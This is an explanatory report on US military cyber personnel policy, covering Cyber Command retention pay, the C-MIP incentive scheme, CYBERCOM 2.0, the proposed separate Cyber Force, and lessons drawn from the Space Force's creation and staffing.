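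A retention bonus can save money even if most of the people who take it would have stayed anyway. The Army offered enlisted soldiers with ION certification $92,000 each over six years, and officials estimated that replacing one would cost about $400,000. Bonuses for 100 soldiers would cost $9.2 million, the same as replacing 23 of them, so the Army would save money if at least 24 would otherwise have left. In 2017 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop measures of whether such payments used money efficiently, but the Pentagon had not done so by late 2022.

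Cyber Command can also lose operators who stay in the military. According to *Senate Hearing 115-674, Part 8*, senators heard one year that 127 Air Force cyber officers had left the Cyber Mission Force after finishing their tours. A senator at the hearing described this as an isolated incident. For years the main remedy was informal. Army and Navy officials said they could sometimes extend a person's posting or find them another one in the same place.

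CYBERCOM 2.0 would make longer cyber careers normal. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2026 that operators would no longer have to move on after a single tour. In the illustrative model, a second three-year tour cuts the staff a command needs from 200 to 133, so this change may be the most valuable part of the plan. At the time, it was still one of many proposals in a programme of 97 tasks.

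Another approach is to hire people who already have the skills. A direct commission makes a qualified civilian an officer without the usual route through a military academy or officer school, and advocates of a separate cyber service cite it. Direct commissions save training time only if the services accept experience in place of courses, as they have often done for people already in the force. According to GAO, members of the Cyber Mission Force requested about 700 exemptions between 2013 and 2018, and about 85 per cent of applicants were excused from at least one course, though one course may be a small part of the total. Cyber Command had not listed the tasks that each foundational course taught, which made it hard for the services to judge whether someone's experience could replace a course.

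Civilian staff can stay in one job for many years because they don't rotate between military postings. The Pentagon hires many of its cyber civilians through the Cyber Excepted Service, a personnel system with more flexible hiring and pay rules than the ordinary civil service. Evidence on civilian careers tends to cover management steps. GAO's *Navy Cyber Personnel*, for example, tracked which recommendations from earlier studies the Navy had implemented by March 2024. That progress may help, but it doesn't measure how many civilians the Navy hired or how long they stayed.

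### Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay

Extra pay for the same job has varied widely between services. When GAO examined it in 2022, the Army was paying IONs an extra $1,000 to $1,500 a month, while the Navy paid $150 to $300. Marines in cyber jobs who received such pay averaged $364 a month in 2021, and the Air Force offered none. Montgomery said on FDD's call that most people in uniform can accept their own pay, but not a colleague from another service earning more with the same or worse credentials. He added that money contributed to departures, but the main factor was frustration with how the government organised cyber work.

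Cyber Command has had authority since 2017 to oversee incentive pay for its teams. The law requires it to act "in coordination with the military service chiefs", and Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member, says this clause left the command unable to use that authority. Stiefel co-chaired the commission that drew up a plan for a separate cyber service.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a common scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, or C-MIP. Skill pay rises as a person moves from basic to senior to master level in one of five roles: cyberspace operator, exploitation analyst, capabilities developer, host analyst and network analyst. People who take on special duties receive a separate payment. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the announcement omitted the amounts and how to qualify.

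Some troops faced pay cuts because C-MIP would also replace the services' own schemes. The Army already paid $200 to $1,500 a month on a similar three-level scale, according to the U.S. Army's *FACT SHEET*, and many soldiers would receive less under C-MIP. Lawrence (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’* that internal documents showed losses of $100 to $1,000 a month. A small group of masters would gain as much as $3,500 a month, according to Bloomberg's *US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut in Controversial Plan* (2026). Eligible sailors would generally gain because the Navy had paid so little before.

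The launch was rushed. The services received the Pentagon's guidance three weeks before the start date of 1 October, and the Air Force was still finalising its version in the last days of September. The Army's top cyber officer sent subordinate leaders talking points, one of which suggested discussing a loan programme with worried soldiers. The source of the money was also unclear because Congress had not passed a new budget. A former defence official told Lawrence that the Pentagon had wanted to show that it valued these skills, but that a launch that looked incomplete would do "the exact opposite".

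The Pentagon then postponed the cuts with a memo dated 1 October, the day the new scheme began. Until 30 September 2027, people who are qualified in the five roles and serve in the Cyber Mission Force or its supporting headquarters receive the higher of the new pay and the old, while other cyber troops stay on their service's old scheme (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*). This one-year guarantee allowed Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, to tell a conference on 12 October that "Nobody's losing pay" (Ceder, 2026, *'Nobody's losing pay'*).

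Suppose, using invented amounts, that a basic-level soldier received $900 a month under the Army's scheme and qualifies for $300 under C-MIP. The soldier keeps the $900 until the end of September 2027, then loses $600 a month unless they have reached a higher level. A year may not be long enough to do that, because advanced courses take a long time and people often have to wait for them. The Pentagon says it will review the transition before it ends to check that everyone has had a fair chance to improve.

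C-MIP directs money at the shortage Montgomery described, since masters gain the most. But future masters have to come from the people at basic and senior level, who would take the cuts. Some of them may leave just after the military has paid for their training, before it has had much work in return.

The Pentagon has reported that more than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force earned higher qualifications between June and October 2026 and will receive more pay under C-MIP. That is about 1,300 people if the force still has around 6,200, as it did in 2018. So many people can hardly have learned advanced skills in four months, so some probably already had them and only needed the certificate. Their certificates would still help Cyber Command know what skills its people have, but the number of new masters may be much smaller. The Pentagon declined to give a breakdown, citing operational security.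 The services have until 1 January 2027 to submit revised pay plans.

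## The dispute over a separate Cyber Force

A common pay scheme for cyber operators is hard to run because four services supply people to one command, and each has its own career rules and a job it considers more pressing than cyber. Some critics conclude that the United States needs a separate service, a Cyber Force, to take over force generation. The Pentagon has instead chosen CYBERCOM 2.0, which leaves the services in charge of their people but gives Cyber Command more say in choosing, training and assigning them.

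### Four services with other priorities

A service chief who is short of people has reason to fill an armoured brigade before sending another analyst to Cyber Command, because the brigade helps the chief's own service and the analyst would help a commander outside it. Experts and former officials cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’* expect such a chief to think of Cyber Command last. In September 2025, Admiral Michael Gilday, a former head of the Navy, was asked whether he had given cyber readiness the same priority as ships, aircraft and submarines. He said he had done it "not as effectively".

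Cyber Command has limited means of changing a service chief's mind. Congress has given it control over the cyber operations budget, purchasing powers and the right to set training standards. These powers are called "service-like authorities" because military services normally hold them. But the chiefs still control their own personnel. When they clash with combatant commanders, "the service chiefs win 100 percent of the time", Joshua Stiefel said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*. Stiefel favours a new service and is surely exaggerating, but the nine-year wait for common incentive pay is a good example of the problem.

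The services also decide who becomes a general or admiral. Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, complained that of about 13 such officers assigned to Cyber Command, only one had a cyber background, and that officer held the lowest general's rank. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force*, quote the remark as typical of wider concern. An ambitious young cyber operator could reasonably conclude that officers are more likely to reach the top ranks if they specialize in tanks or ships.

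All of this can happen without bad faith. The Navy exists to fight at sea, and a chief who left submarines short of crew to fill cyber teams would be doing the job badly.

### What CYBERCOM 2.0 changes

General Paul Nakasone introduced the original CYBERCOM 2.0 plan around the start of 2024, shortly before leaving Cyber Command. The Biden administration approved a version at the end of its term. Trump's officials first asked the command to speed it up, then sent it back for more work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the revised plan on 6 November 2025.

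The plan creates three organisations. A Cyber Talent Management Organization will find, recruit and try to keep suitable people. An Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center will teach the skills needed for particular missions. A Cyber Innovation Warfare Center will develop tools and get them to operators quickly. The plan is also meant to give teams a cycle of duty they can sustain.

Suppose Cyber Command needs 40 more analysts to look for ways into foreign networks, and each service must supply ten. Under CYBERCOM 2.0, the new organisations can screen and train the candidates, but the Navy still has to recruit its ten. If it finds only four, Cyber Command's commander can protest to the Navy or the Secretary of Defense, but has no clear power to make the Navy find the other six.

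The table compares this division of work with the one a Cyber Force would bring.

| Task | Older system | CYBERCOM 2.0 | Cyber Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Four services | Four services, with Cyber Command screening candidates | Cyber Force |
| Advanced training | Mostly the services | A centre led by Cyber Command | Cyber Force |
| Promotion | Four services | Four services | Cyber Force |
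| Commanding operations | Cyber Command | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |
| Running each service's everyday networks | That service | That service | That service |

Former officials told Breaking Defense that the plan mostly makes better use of powers the command already had. It is uncertain whether the command can use them. Chris Weggeman, a retired lieutenant general who led the Air Force's cyber component, says Cyber Command has received all the authority and money it asked for but is "undermanned" and lacks enough experienced people to turn them into results. The command already struggles to get staff from the services, and it now needs more people to run three new organisations.

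Stiefel also sees a gap in the plan, which has no intelligence centre devoted to foreign networks. Commanders have repeatedly said they need one. Without it, Cyber Command will presumably keep relying heavily on the NSA for intelligence on those networks.

### The Special Operations Command precedent

CYBERCOM 2.0 follows a respected model, Special Operations Command, the combatant command for Green Berets, Navy SEALs and similar units. The services recruit, pay and promote these troops, while Special Operations Command oversees their specialised training and has its own budget, Major Force Program 11, for equipment that only they need. An assistant secretary looks after the command's interests in the Pentagon, much as a civilian secretary does for a service. Cyber Command's newer powers follow this pattern, and it has also had an assistant secretary since the defence act for 2023.

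Special Operations Command gets excellent specialists from four services without being a service itself. Opponents of a new service can argue that Cyber Command might do the same once it has had time to use its powers.

Edward Cardon, a retired lieutenant general who once headed Army Cyber Command, thinks the comparison with Special Operations Command fails because the two forces need different equipment. Special operators use many of the same rifles, radios and helicopters as other troops, and the command's own budget pays for their additional equipment. A cyber operator needs very little that the Army buys in bulk. Cardon said on FDD's media call that the Army had given him his capabilities when he commanded a division, but that a cyber force might have to develop its own, and quickly, because attackers now use AI. It would need its own programmers and a career path that lets them be promoted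 without becoming managers.

Recruiting also differs. A commando unit can choose among thousands of fit, disciplined soldiers whom the Army would have wanted anyway. Ordinary military recruiting doesn't produce a similar pool of programmers, so Cyber Command has fewer good candidates, however well it screens them.

Stiefel claims more broadly that no other combatant command both generates and employs forces and that the model "has never worked". Special Operations Command is a difficult case for this argument, because since the late 1980s it has trained and equipped the forces it uses, though it doesn't recruit them. Cardon's objection about workload is better. If CYBERCOM 2.0 went as far as it logically could, one officer would command cyber operations, generate the forces for them and direct the NSA, whereas the head of Special Operations Command doesn't also run an intelligence agency.

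### A blueprint for a Cyber Force

The most detailed plan for a new service came out on 3 June 2026, from a commission set up by FDD and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. At the commission's launch, CSIS (2025) asked it to recommend how to organise a new service. The members therefore began by assuming that the president had already ordered one, as The Record's *New cyber force would cost up to $11 billion to start* explains. Their report covers how to carry out such an order, so it is not independent evidence that the order would be wise.

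The commission had 22 members, among them retired officers, industry leaders and former heads of the services' cyber components. Over ten months they debated the design, drew on interviews with scores of people and heard from veterans of the Space Force. They knew the subject well, but several had already taken a position on a Cyber Force. Montgomery had pitched one to Trump the year before. Stiefel, who co-chaired the commission with Cardon, works for a defence technology firm. Members still disagreed, including on where in the Pentagon a Cyber Force should sit.

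The proposed service would have about 20,000 active-duty members, 3,500 to 5,000 people in a Cyber National Guard, and 6,000 civilians. The active force alone would be more than three times the size of the Cyber Mission Force in 2018. It would still be small compared with the Pentagon's entire cyber workforce of about 225,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain*.

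Most of that workforce would stay where it is because the commission limited the new service to offensive and defensive operations. The service would break into enemies' networks and, when invited, hunt for intruders in allies' networks. System administrators who keep an air base's email running would remain in the Air Force. An earlier plan, FDD's *Building the Future US Cyber Force* (2025), set a similar limit and also left related new technologies such as AI outside the core mission. A Cyber Force built on that plan would therefore not be the Pentagon's main source of AI specialists.

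The most unusual proposal is to have no enlisted ranks. Everyone in uniform would be either a commissioned officer, on a management track, or a warrant officer, a rank for technical experts. Stiefel argues that anyone who gets through cyber training has earned a warrant officer's standing, and that staff in other services would see from the rank that its holder knows the work. The rank would also bring higher pay. Some experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* reject the premise that enlisted people won't join or stay without officer-level pay.

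Civilians would do much of the work. Montgomery can imagine some units being half civilian, including people who "don't fit well in a military uniform". These civilians could spend their careers designing tools, without taking postings in recruitment or attending leadership courses. Cardon also wants team sizes to vary. He ran a task force against the Islamic State that brought together whatever specialists a problem needed, and says a team might have three people instead of 40.

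Montgomery hopes that roughly 80 per cent of operators would be in operations at any time, with roughly 10 per cent in training and the rest teaching or recruiting. If clearance and training take 1.5 years, as in the earlier example, trainees make up a tenth of the force only when people stay for 15 years on average. If the service hired people who needed six months of preparation, an average of five years would be enough. Meeting the target therefore depends heavily on hiring people who already have the skills, or on keeping operators far longer than the services do now.

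The commission did not settle where to place the service. It could be part of the Department of the Army, as the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy. The Army, like a cyber force, plans around individuals more than ships or aircraft. But the new service might get little attention beside a much larger one, and some members warned that the Army had struggled to absorb cyber operators into its culture. A separate department would avoid these problems, though the commission expected creating one to take "significant time and resources", according to the Congressional Research Service.

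### Disruption and delay

Opponents worry most that the change would disrupt operations. A new service would have to take people, schools and budgets from four organisations at once, while its senior staff worked out ranks, promotion rules and legal powers. "Whatever you do, you can't break today's mission", a former senior Cyber Command official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The official complained that the Space Force had spent much of its early effort on uniforms and a song. The official also expected a Cyber Force and Cyber Command to try to do each other's jobs.

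Timothy Haugh, the former commander of Cyber Command, says the argument is "all about time" and would start with low-cost steps that bring the fastest results. Another former official raised the danger of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and said the military could not "take a knee for a couple of years". American officials often say China wants to be ready for such an attack by 2027.

Lonergan and Montgomery reply that Cyber Command's leaders have asked for more time before. Nearly a decade ago Admiral Mike Rogers, then its commander, wanted every team to reach full operational capability before anyone judged the structure. The teams reached it in 2018, and many then fell below readiness standards. Congress later gave the command control of about $2 billion, and in 2024 Charlie Moore, a retired lieutenant general, argued that using those powers would be much quicker than creating a service. CYBERCOM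 2.0 is the latest reason given for waiting. Its training centre is due to open in 2028 and be fully running in 2031, so it would also come too late for a crisis in 2027.

To address the fear of disruption, the commission proposes building the service in phases, and it expects initial operating capability in 12 to 18 months without disturbing current operations, according to MeriTalk. That milestone should be read as cautiously as the teams' "fully operational" label. If the president ordered a Cyber Force in January 2027 and it began work in the first half of 2028, a new officer who joined then and trained for three years to work inside foreign networks would be ready in 2031, the year CYBERCOM 2.0's training centre should be complete. Until then the Cyber Force would depend mainly on people taken from the other services, unless it shortened the training or hired experts from industry.

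CYBERCOM 2.0 has an advantage in the first years because it can persuade trained operators to stay for a second tour without setting up a new school. In the long run, a separate Cyber Force is the stronger option, since its chief would have no fleet or armoured brigade to prioritise over cyber operations.

The Pentagon may be able to pursue CYBERCOM 2.0 without ruling out a separate Cyber Force. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told senators in January 2026 that officials had designed CYBERCOM 2.0 to be "agnostic to the organizational model", so that it could serve the present system or a future Cyber Force. Former officials also told Breaking Defense that the three new centres would be necessary either way. The Pentagon could build them now and transfer them to a new service later. Advocates of a new service have reason to fear that this transfer would never happen, and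 a fixed date and a published readiness target for CYBERCOM 2.0 would reassure them more than another promise.

### Cost

The commission put the initial budget at $10 billion to $11 billion. Stiefel says this is not new money. The administration's request for 2027 already includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, and the rest would be mainly military pay, which the four services now fund from their own budgets.

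That answer is only partly convincing. The Cyber Force could not keep all of the $7.7 billion, because more than $4 billion of it is for Cyber Command, which would still need money for operations, and some of the remainder is for other bodies, including the NSA. The commission also estimated running costs of about $20 billion a year, nearly twice the start-up budget, which Stiefel's sum would not cover. Using existing money would also mean taking it from other organizations, and Montgomery expects hard bargaining over, for example, how much of the Army's recruiting budget should move.

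Sceptics add that a new service would bring more headquarters staff. Advocates can fairly reply that CYBERCOM 2.0 creates bureaucracy too. Its talent organisation resembles parts of the Army's recruiting and personnel commands, and its training centre overlaps with the Army's Cyber School. Lonergan and Montgomery point out that the other services have their own equivalents.

### Separation from land, sea and air units

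Military hackers sometimes need to work near their targets rather than over the internet from Maryland. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that adversaries increasingly put military systems on closed networks because they know the internet is vulnerable. To reach such a network, someone may have to get close and send code by radio. The Air Force's EA-37 Compass Call, a converted business jet, jams enemy electronics and can also deliver cyber effects.

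A mission like that combines cyber work with flying and electronic warfare. If the cyber operator belongs to another service, the crew may have trained together less, and the commander may have to request a specialist from outside the Air Force at short notice. An infantry division or a fleet could have the same difficulty. The Congressional Research Service also reports a concern that a separate service would cut cyber off from electronic warfare and psychological operations, which are often directed at the same target.

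Stiefel replies that the services would keep cyber staff for their own missions, much as the Army and Navy kept aircraft after the Air Force became independent. This is a sensible answer to Clark, but it weakens the case for consolidation because five services would then compete for scarce cyber talent instead of four. The Pentagon would also need a rule for assigning operators whom both the Air Force and the Cyber Force want. The commission's distinction between cyber operations and everyday networks does not provide that rule, because code sent from an aircraft is plainly an operation.

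Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, would start by asking how many cyber operators need to be in uniform. If most do, an independent service becomes more attractive; otherwise, the Pentagon could hire more civilians without creating one. Jen Easterly, a former Army cyber officer who later ran the government's civilian cyber defence agency, told a National Academies committee in May 2026 that it would not feel natural to have active-duty troops defending private infrastructure. The commission allowed for many civilians, but it could not answer Harrison's question neutrally because it assumed a military service from the outset.

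### The votes of 2026

The commission timed its report for the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress usually uses to make changes to the armed forces. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, offered an amendment to create a Cyber Force within the Department of the Army. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected it in June by 14 votes to 13, and the full Senate did not vote on it. The committee advanced separate provisions on Cyber Command's role and resources, according to *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026).

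The committee voted without the study best placed to inform its decision. Congress had ordered the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, to examine whether a Cyber Force was feasible, but in early June the results were still some months away. The margin was one vote, so a clear finding in either direction could matter if Gillibrand tries again.

In the House, Fallon had voiced support for a Cyber Force and seemed a possible sponsor of a similar amendment. The timing was poor, because the House Armed Services Committee took up its bill on 4 June, the day after the commission published its report. The committee approved the bill that day by 44 votes to 12, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee followed on 12 June by 18 to 9.

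The bill then ran into disputes unrelated to cyber. Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July over the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached new voter identification requirements (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for those requirements, while Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the requirements reached his desk.

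The bill seems to have remained unfinished well into the autumn. On 6 October the US Chamber of Commerce was still writing to the leaders of both armed services committees about its contents. In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee were preparing a separate bill to fund the Pentagon, and their summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorisation bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. CYBERCOM 2.0 did not depend on the outcome, because the Pentagon had approved it under powers Cyber Command already held.

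## The Space Force and the services it drew from

The Space Force was created in December 2019 and is the first new American armed service since the Air Force separated from the Army in 1947. Its members, called guardians, operate satellites, watch for missile launches and run the military's launch sites. Supporters of a Cyber Force cite it as a precedent. Most of the first guardians had already been doing the same jobs in the Air Force, so the Space Force is a better precedent for giving existing specialists their own service than for finding new ones.

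### From commission to law

The *Executive Summary* (January 2001) of the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management and Organization found that the Pentagon had no single budget for space. One account might pay for a satellite and another for the ground terminals that received its signals, so the two programmes' schedules could diverge. The Air Force bought most of the military's satellites but, in the commission's view, treated space as less important than flying. Only Air Force officers with flying qualifications led the joint headquarters for space. Similarly, officers without a cyber background have held most of the senior posts at Cyber Command.

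The commission is usually named after Donald Rumsfeld, who chaired it until George W. Bush chose him as defence secretary. It wanted the Air Force to reform itself first. It said a Space Corps inside the Air Force might be appropriate in the "mid term", and a separate military department later.

The attacks of September 2001 changed the Pentagon's priorities. In 2002 the Pentagon disbanded the joint headquarters, Space Command. Strategic Command took over its remaining duties (Dolman, 2019).

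In June 2017 two members of the House, Mike Rogers of Alabama (not the admiral who led Cyber Command) and Jim Cooper of Tennessee, revived the idea of a Space Corps. Their proposal required the corps to be set up by 1 January 2019 as a separate service under the Secretary of the Air Force, the American Legion (2017) reported. For more than two decades, GAO and others had found that fragmented management of military space contributed to delays, cancellations and higher costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward the Creation of a U.S. “Space Force”* (2018).

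Scully wrote in *Toward a Space Corps?* that the leaders of the existing services all opposed the plan for a Space Corps. Heather Wilson, the Secretary of the Air Force, argued that it would add boxes to the organisation chart and cost more money. Her alternative was a new deputy chief of staff for space within the Air Force. The House voted to create the Space Corps and the Senate voted to ban it, according to Venable's *Creating a “Space Corps” Is Not the Solution to U.S. Space Problems* (2017). The final bill left the Space Corps out.

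President Trump reopened the question in June 2018 by directing the Pentagon to create a Space Force as a branch equal to the Air Force. The Pentagon's more modest proposal of February 2019 put the new service inside the Department of the Air Force. *Space Force or Space Corps?* (Johnson 2019) describes Congress as lukewarm at first, but that spring both armed services committees passed their own versions. The law of December 2019 kept the president's name for the service and roughly the structure that Rogers and Cooper had proposed. The chief of the Space Force reports to the Secretary of the Air Force, much as the head of the Marine Corps reports to the Secretary of the Navy.

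### Space Force and Space Command

Space Command is the combatant command for space. The Pentagon re-established it in August 2019, four months before the Space Force was created. Air Force Space Command was a separate organization within the Air Force that trained and equipped space units. It became the core of the Space Force.

A crew in Colorado that watches for missile launches belongs to the Space Force but takes its operational orders from Space Command, much as an Army cyber team takes them from Cyber Command. The crew's doctors and the guards at the base gate probably belong to the Air Force.

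Crews like this one rarely deploy. They watch the same screens from the same base all year, which leaves them little time to practise for an enemy who jams or attacks their satellites. The Space Force therefore designed a cycle with three phases, called Prepare, Ready and Commit, that gives crews time away from daily operations to train. The cycle needs spare crews, and in 2023 the service's operational command thought it was nearly 2,000 military people short. In early 2025 its leaders recalculated the estimated shortfall from the number of crews each mission needs and lowered it to several hundred, according to GAO's *Space Force* (2026).

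### Who moved and who stayed

The first transfer was largely a change of name. The Secretary of the Air Force redesignated Air Force Space Command as the Space Force and reassigned its people. From September 2020, airmen in space jobs formally joined the new service in large batches, and space staff from elsewhere in the Air Force followed.

The Army and Navy transferred their communications satellite units to the Space Force in 2022, including the Army's 53rd Signal Battalion, which became the 53rd Space Operations Squadron. The Space Development Agency, which buys satellites, moved the same year, and the Army's missile-warning ground stations followed in October 2023. The table adds up GAO's figures for these transfers through fiscal 2025.

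| Origin | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Space Command | 5,035 | 3,368 | 8,403 |
| Rest of the Air Force | 1,546 | 643 | 2,189 |
| Army | 392 | 207 | 599 |
| Navy | 17 | 79 | 96 |
| Space Development Agency | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| All transfers | 6,990 | 4,364 | 11,354 |

The Air Force supplied 93 per cent of the people who transferred to the Space Force. A Cyber Force would be harder to start, because the Army and Navy each supply more Cyber Mission Force teams than the Air Force does, and no single service could provide most of its people by renaming a headquarters.

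Individuals from other services could also apply. More than 3,700 soldiers, sailors and marines did so before the first selection in 2021, and the Space Force took 50. The new service could be so selective because it had already inherited most of the people it needed.

The other services kept the space specialists they considered part of their own operations. The Army kept a space brigade that supports ground troops, and the Navy kept officers who plan how forces at sea use satellites. The Air Force kept the engineers, police and medical staff who run the bases, including those that now belong to the Space Force.

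The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which develops and operates the country's spy satellites, stayed out of the Space Force under Trump's directive of February 2019. The NRO belongs to the Defense Department, but its budget is part of the national intelligence programme, and the Rumsfeld commission described it as a joint venture between the defence secretary and the head of the intelligence community. Moving it into a military service would have given one partner control of satellites that the other relies on to inform the president. This conflict resembles the one between Cyber Command and the NSA, but here Washington kept the organisations apart.

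Merging the NRO with the Space Force also carried a practical risk. At the NRO, the same people help to buy a satellite and then operate it, and they can use what they learn from operating it to improve the next design. The commission called this a "cradle-to-grave" approach. The Air Force had put buyers and operators in separate commands, and a merged organization might have adopted either arrangement. The NRO stayed separate, with the Space Force providing it with staff, and the United States still has two large buyers of national security satellites.

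### The fight over the Air National Guard

The longest dispute concerned fewer than 600 people in the Air National Guard, which consists mostly of part-time airmen who serve under their state governors unless the federal government calls them up. Some Guard units did space work, such as missile warning and electronic warfare. After 2019 they supported Space Force missions but still belonged to the Guard.

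Leaving the units where they were would have made the Space Force depend on a part-time force that it did not train or promote. Another option was to create a separate Space National Guard, but the Congressional Budget Office thought the larger of two designs could cost nearly $500 million a year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Space Guard cost*. The Department of the Air Force preferred to move the units into the Space Force, which it called "by far the most advisable" option.

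Federal law required governors' approval for Air Guard transfers to the Space Force. In spring 2024, the department asked Congress to waive this requirement through Legislative Proposal 480. The proposal would affect 578 people in six states and at the Guard's headquarters, Newsday reported. Fifty-five governors of states and territories and more than 120 members of Congress objected, according to *Air Guard Transfers to Space Force Appear Likely as Senators Backtrack* (2025).

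The precedent mattered to the 55 governors, probably more than the loss of so few people, since most of them had no space units to lose. If Congress could take these units without a governor's consent, it could later take a transport squadron that a state relies on after a hurricane. States with space units also stood to lose skilled part-time workers if those people had to move away.

The House wanted to give governors a say in the transfer of Air National Guard units to the Space Force, while the Senate was willing to go ahead without them on a smaller scale. The defence act for fiscal 2025 directed the transfer. Trump had promised a Space National Guard during the 2024 campaign, and early in 2025 Senators John Hickenlooper and Mike Crapo introduced a bill to create one and reverse the transfer. In April governors complained that nobody had formally notified them, coordinated with them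 or obtained their consent, according to *Governors 'Alarmed' by Looming Transfer of Air National Guard Units* (2025). By August Hickenlooper and Crapo were backing down.

On 1 October 2025 the Space Force took over nine Air National Guard missions (George, 2025, *Space Force Enhances Lethality, Streamlines Operations with ANG Mission Transfer*). The airmen in those missions could join the Space Force, retrain for another job in the Guard, or leave the military, a spokesperson told the Guard's association, NGAUS. The Space Force expected about 550 to transfer, 350 of them part-time. If many of them choose to stay in the Guard instead, the Space Force will have to run the missions without much of their experience.

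The argument had lasted nearly six years, having begun almost as soon as the Space Force did, according to *Space Force Will Begin Assuming National Guard Missions in October* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nobody below Congress could overrule the governors. The Air Force gave up more than 10,000 people with less trouble, probably because one secretary was in charge of both services and could settle the terms.

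### A small service and its helpers

A Space National Guard would also have clashed with the Space Force's own personnel system. The Space Force Personnel Management Act of 2023 puts full-time and part-time guardians in one organisation, with the same assignment and promotion process. In the other services, someone who wants to work part-time for a few years normally has to move to a reserve force or the Guard. A guardian with a young child or an offer from a satellite company should be able to reduce their hours and return to full-time work later. The part-time jobs will mostly be in training, mission support and headquarters work, where a missed shift does less harm than in a satellite control room. Up to 1,212 Air Force reservists are due to transfer under the act, 812 of them into part-time roles.

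It was too early in 2026 to tell whether the act keeps people longer. Officials told GAO that the service struggled to keep cyber and intelligence specialists, but GAO gave no retention rate.

The Space Force can also offer direct commissions to experienced cyber specialists, but this has not solved its shortage. GAO reported that the service had identified a critical lack of cyber expertise. In summer 2025 the Space Force moved its cyber defenders into the squadrons that operate satellites, but the teams were so small that they left gaps in coverage. Some also spent their time on ordinary IT support.

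The Space Force has nearly equal numbers of officers and enlisted guardians, whereas the services average about four enlisted people per officer. Civilians make up a third of the force, and 39 per cent of their posts require a degree in science, engineering or mathematics. The Space Force's leaders wanted a lean service, but they could keep it small only because other people do much of the work.

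| Group | Number in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Officers | 4,649 |
| Enlisted guardians | 5,336 |
| Civilian guardians | 5,407 |
| Air Force staff supporting the Space Force | 7,296 |
| Contractors, full-time equivalent | about 17,100 |

By this count, guardians are only about 39 per cent of nearly 40,000 people. The contractor figure is rough because officials derive it by dividing contract spending by estimated working hours. Without an exact count, they cannot easily tell which jobs would be cheaper to bring in-house.

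### Losing civilians while the budget doubles

In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees paid leave until September if they agreed to resign, and the Pentagon froze civilian hiring. The Space Force lost about 14 per cent of its civilians (roughly 780 people), according to Air Force Times' *Space Force must continue to rebuild civilian personnel staff after cuts*. Because it had been planning to grow, it expected to end the year nearly 1,000 civilians below its target. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the service, called this an "outsized impact" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Losing 14 Percent of Civilian Workers*.

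The Space Force depends on civilians to buy its satellites, so it was unusually exposed to the cuts, which were not designed for it. An order to return to the office made matters worse because the service had been recruiting people wherever they lived. It got permission to hire a little over a hundred civilians for critical posts during the freeze, far fewer than it had lost.

The Department of the Air Force then requested $71.1 billion for the Space Force for fiscal 2027, up from the $31.6 billion Congress had given it for 2026. Defense One reported in *Space Force scrambles to repair workforce as massive budget increase looms* (2026) that Space Systems Command, which does most of the buying, had lost about 10 per cent of its workforce. This contradicted Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, who said the cuts had spared space acquisition. The head of Space Systems Command was trying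 to hire 100 civilians a month, but the command had never hired more than 66 in a month.

Uniformed numbers are due to rise too. In January 2026 the service was adding about 500 troops a year, and its vice chief, General Shawn Bratton, thought it needed to add 1,000 a year for a decade (Defense One, 2026). By September the plan was to add 10,000 guardians in five years, or 2,000 a year (Stassis, 2026). The 2027 request alone would raise the authorised military strength from 10,400 to 13,200.

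The Space Force does not seem to lack applicants. By February 2026 it had 912 recruits in training or waiting to start, 125 per cent of its goal for the fiscal year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force, Aiming to Double in Size, Blows Past Recruiting Goal*. That implies a goal of about 730, which is also the number the service counted for the whole year, according to Stassis (2026), *Air, Space forces hit recruitment goals, set higher 2027 targets*. The other recruits presumably had to wait for a place. The count of 730 probably leaves out most new officers, but the service would still have to take in several times as many people each year to double in size.

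Training limits how quickly the Space Force can grow. Enlisted guardians take basic training and their first technical courses at Air Force bases, with Air Force instructors. Officials at the Space Force's training command told GAO that they could double the number of enlisted trainees by using contractors and temporary buildings, if they got clear guidance and more resources. Saltzman told senators that the service could not bring everyone in at once. According to ISS Tracker's *Space Force on path to double active-duty force by 2030*, the new missions need about 40 more squadrons, many of which are not yet ready to receive people.

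### Empty posts and unreliable targets

In fiscal 2025 the Space Force had filled 13,509 of the roughly 18,000 posts it said it needed, Federal News Network reported in *Space Force doesn’t know how many personnel it needs, watchdog finds* (2026). About 13 per cent of those posts had no funding, and another 12 per cent were funded but vacant. More recruits would help only with the funded vacancies. The count was taken before most of the civilian departures took effect.

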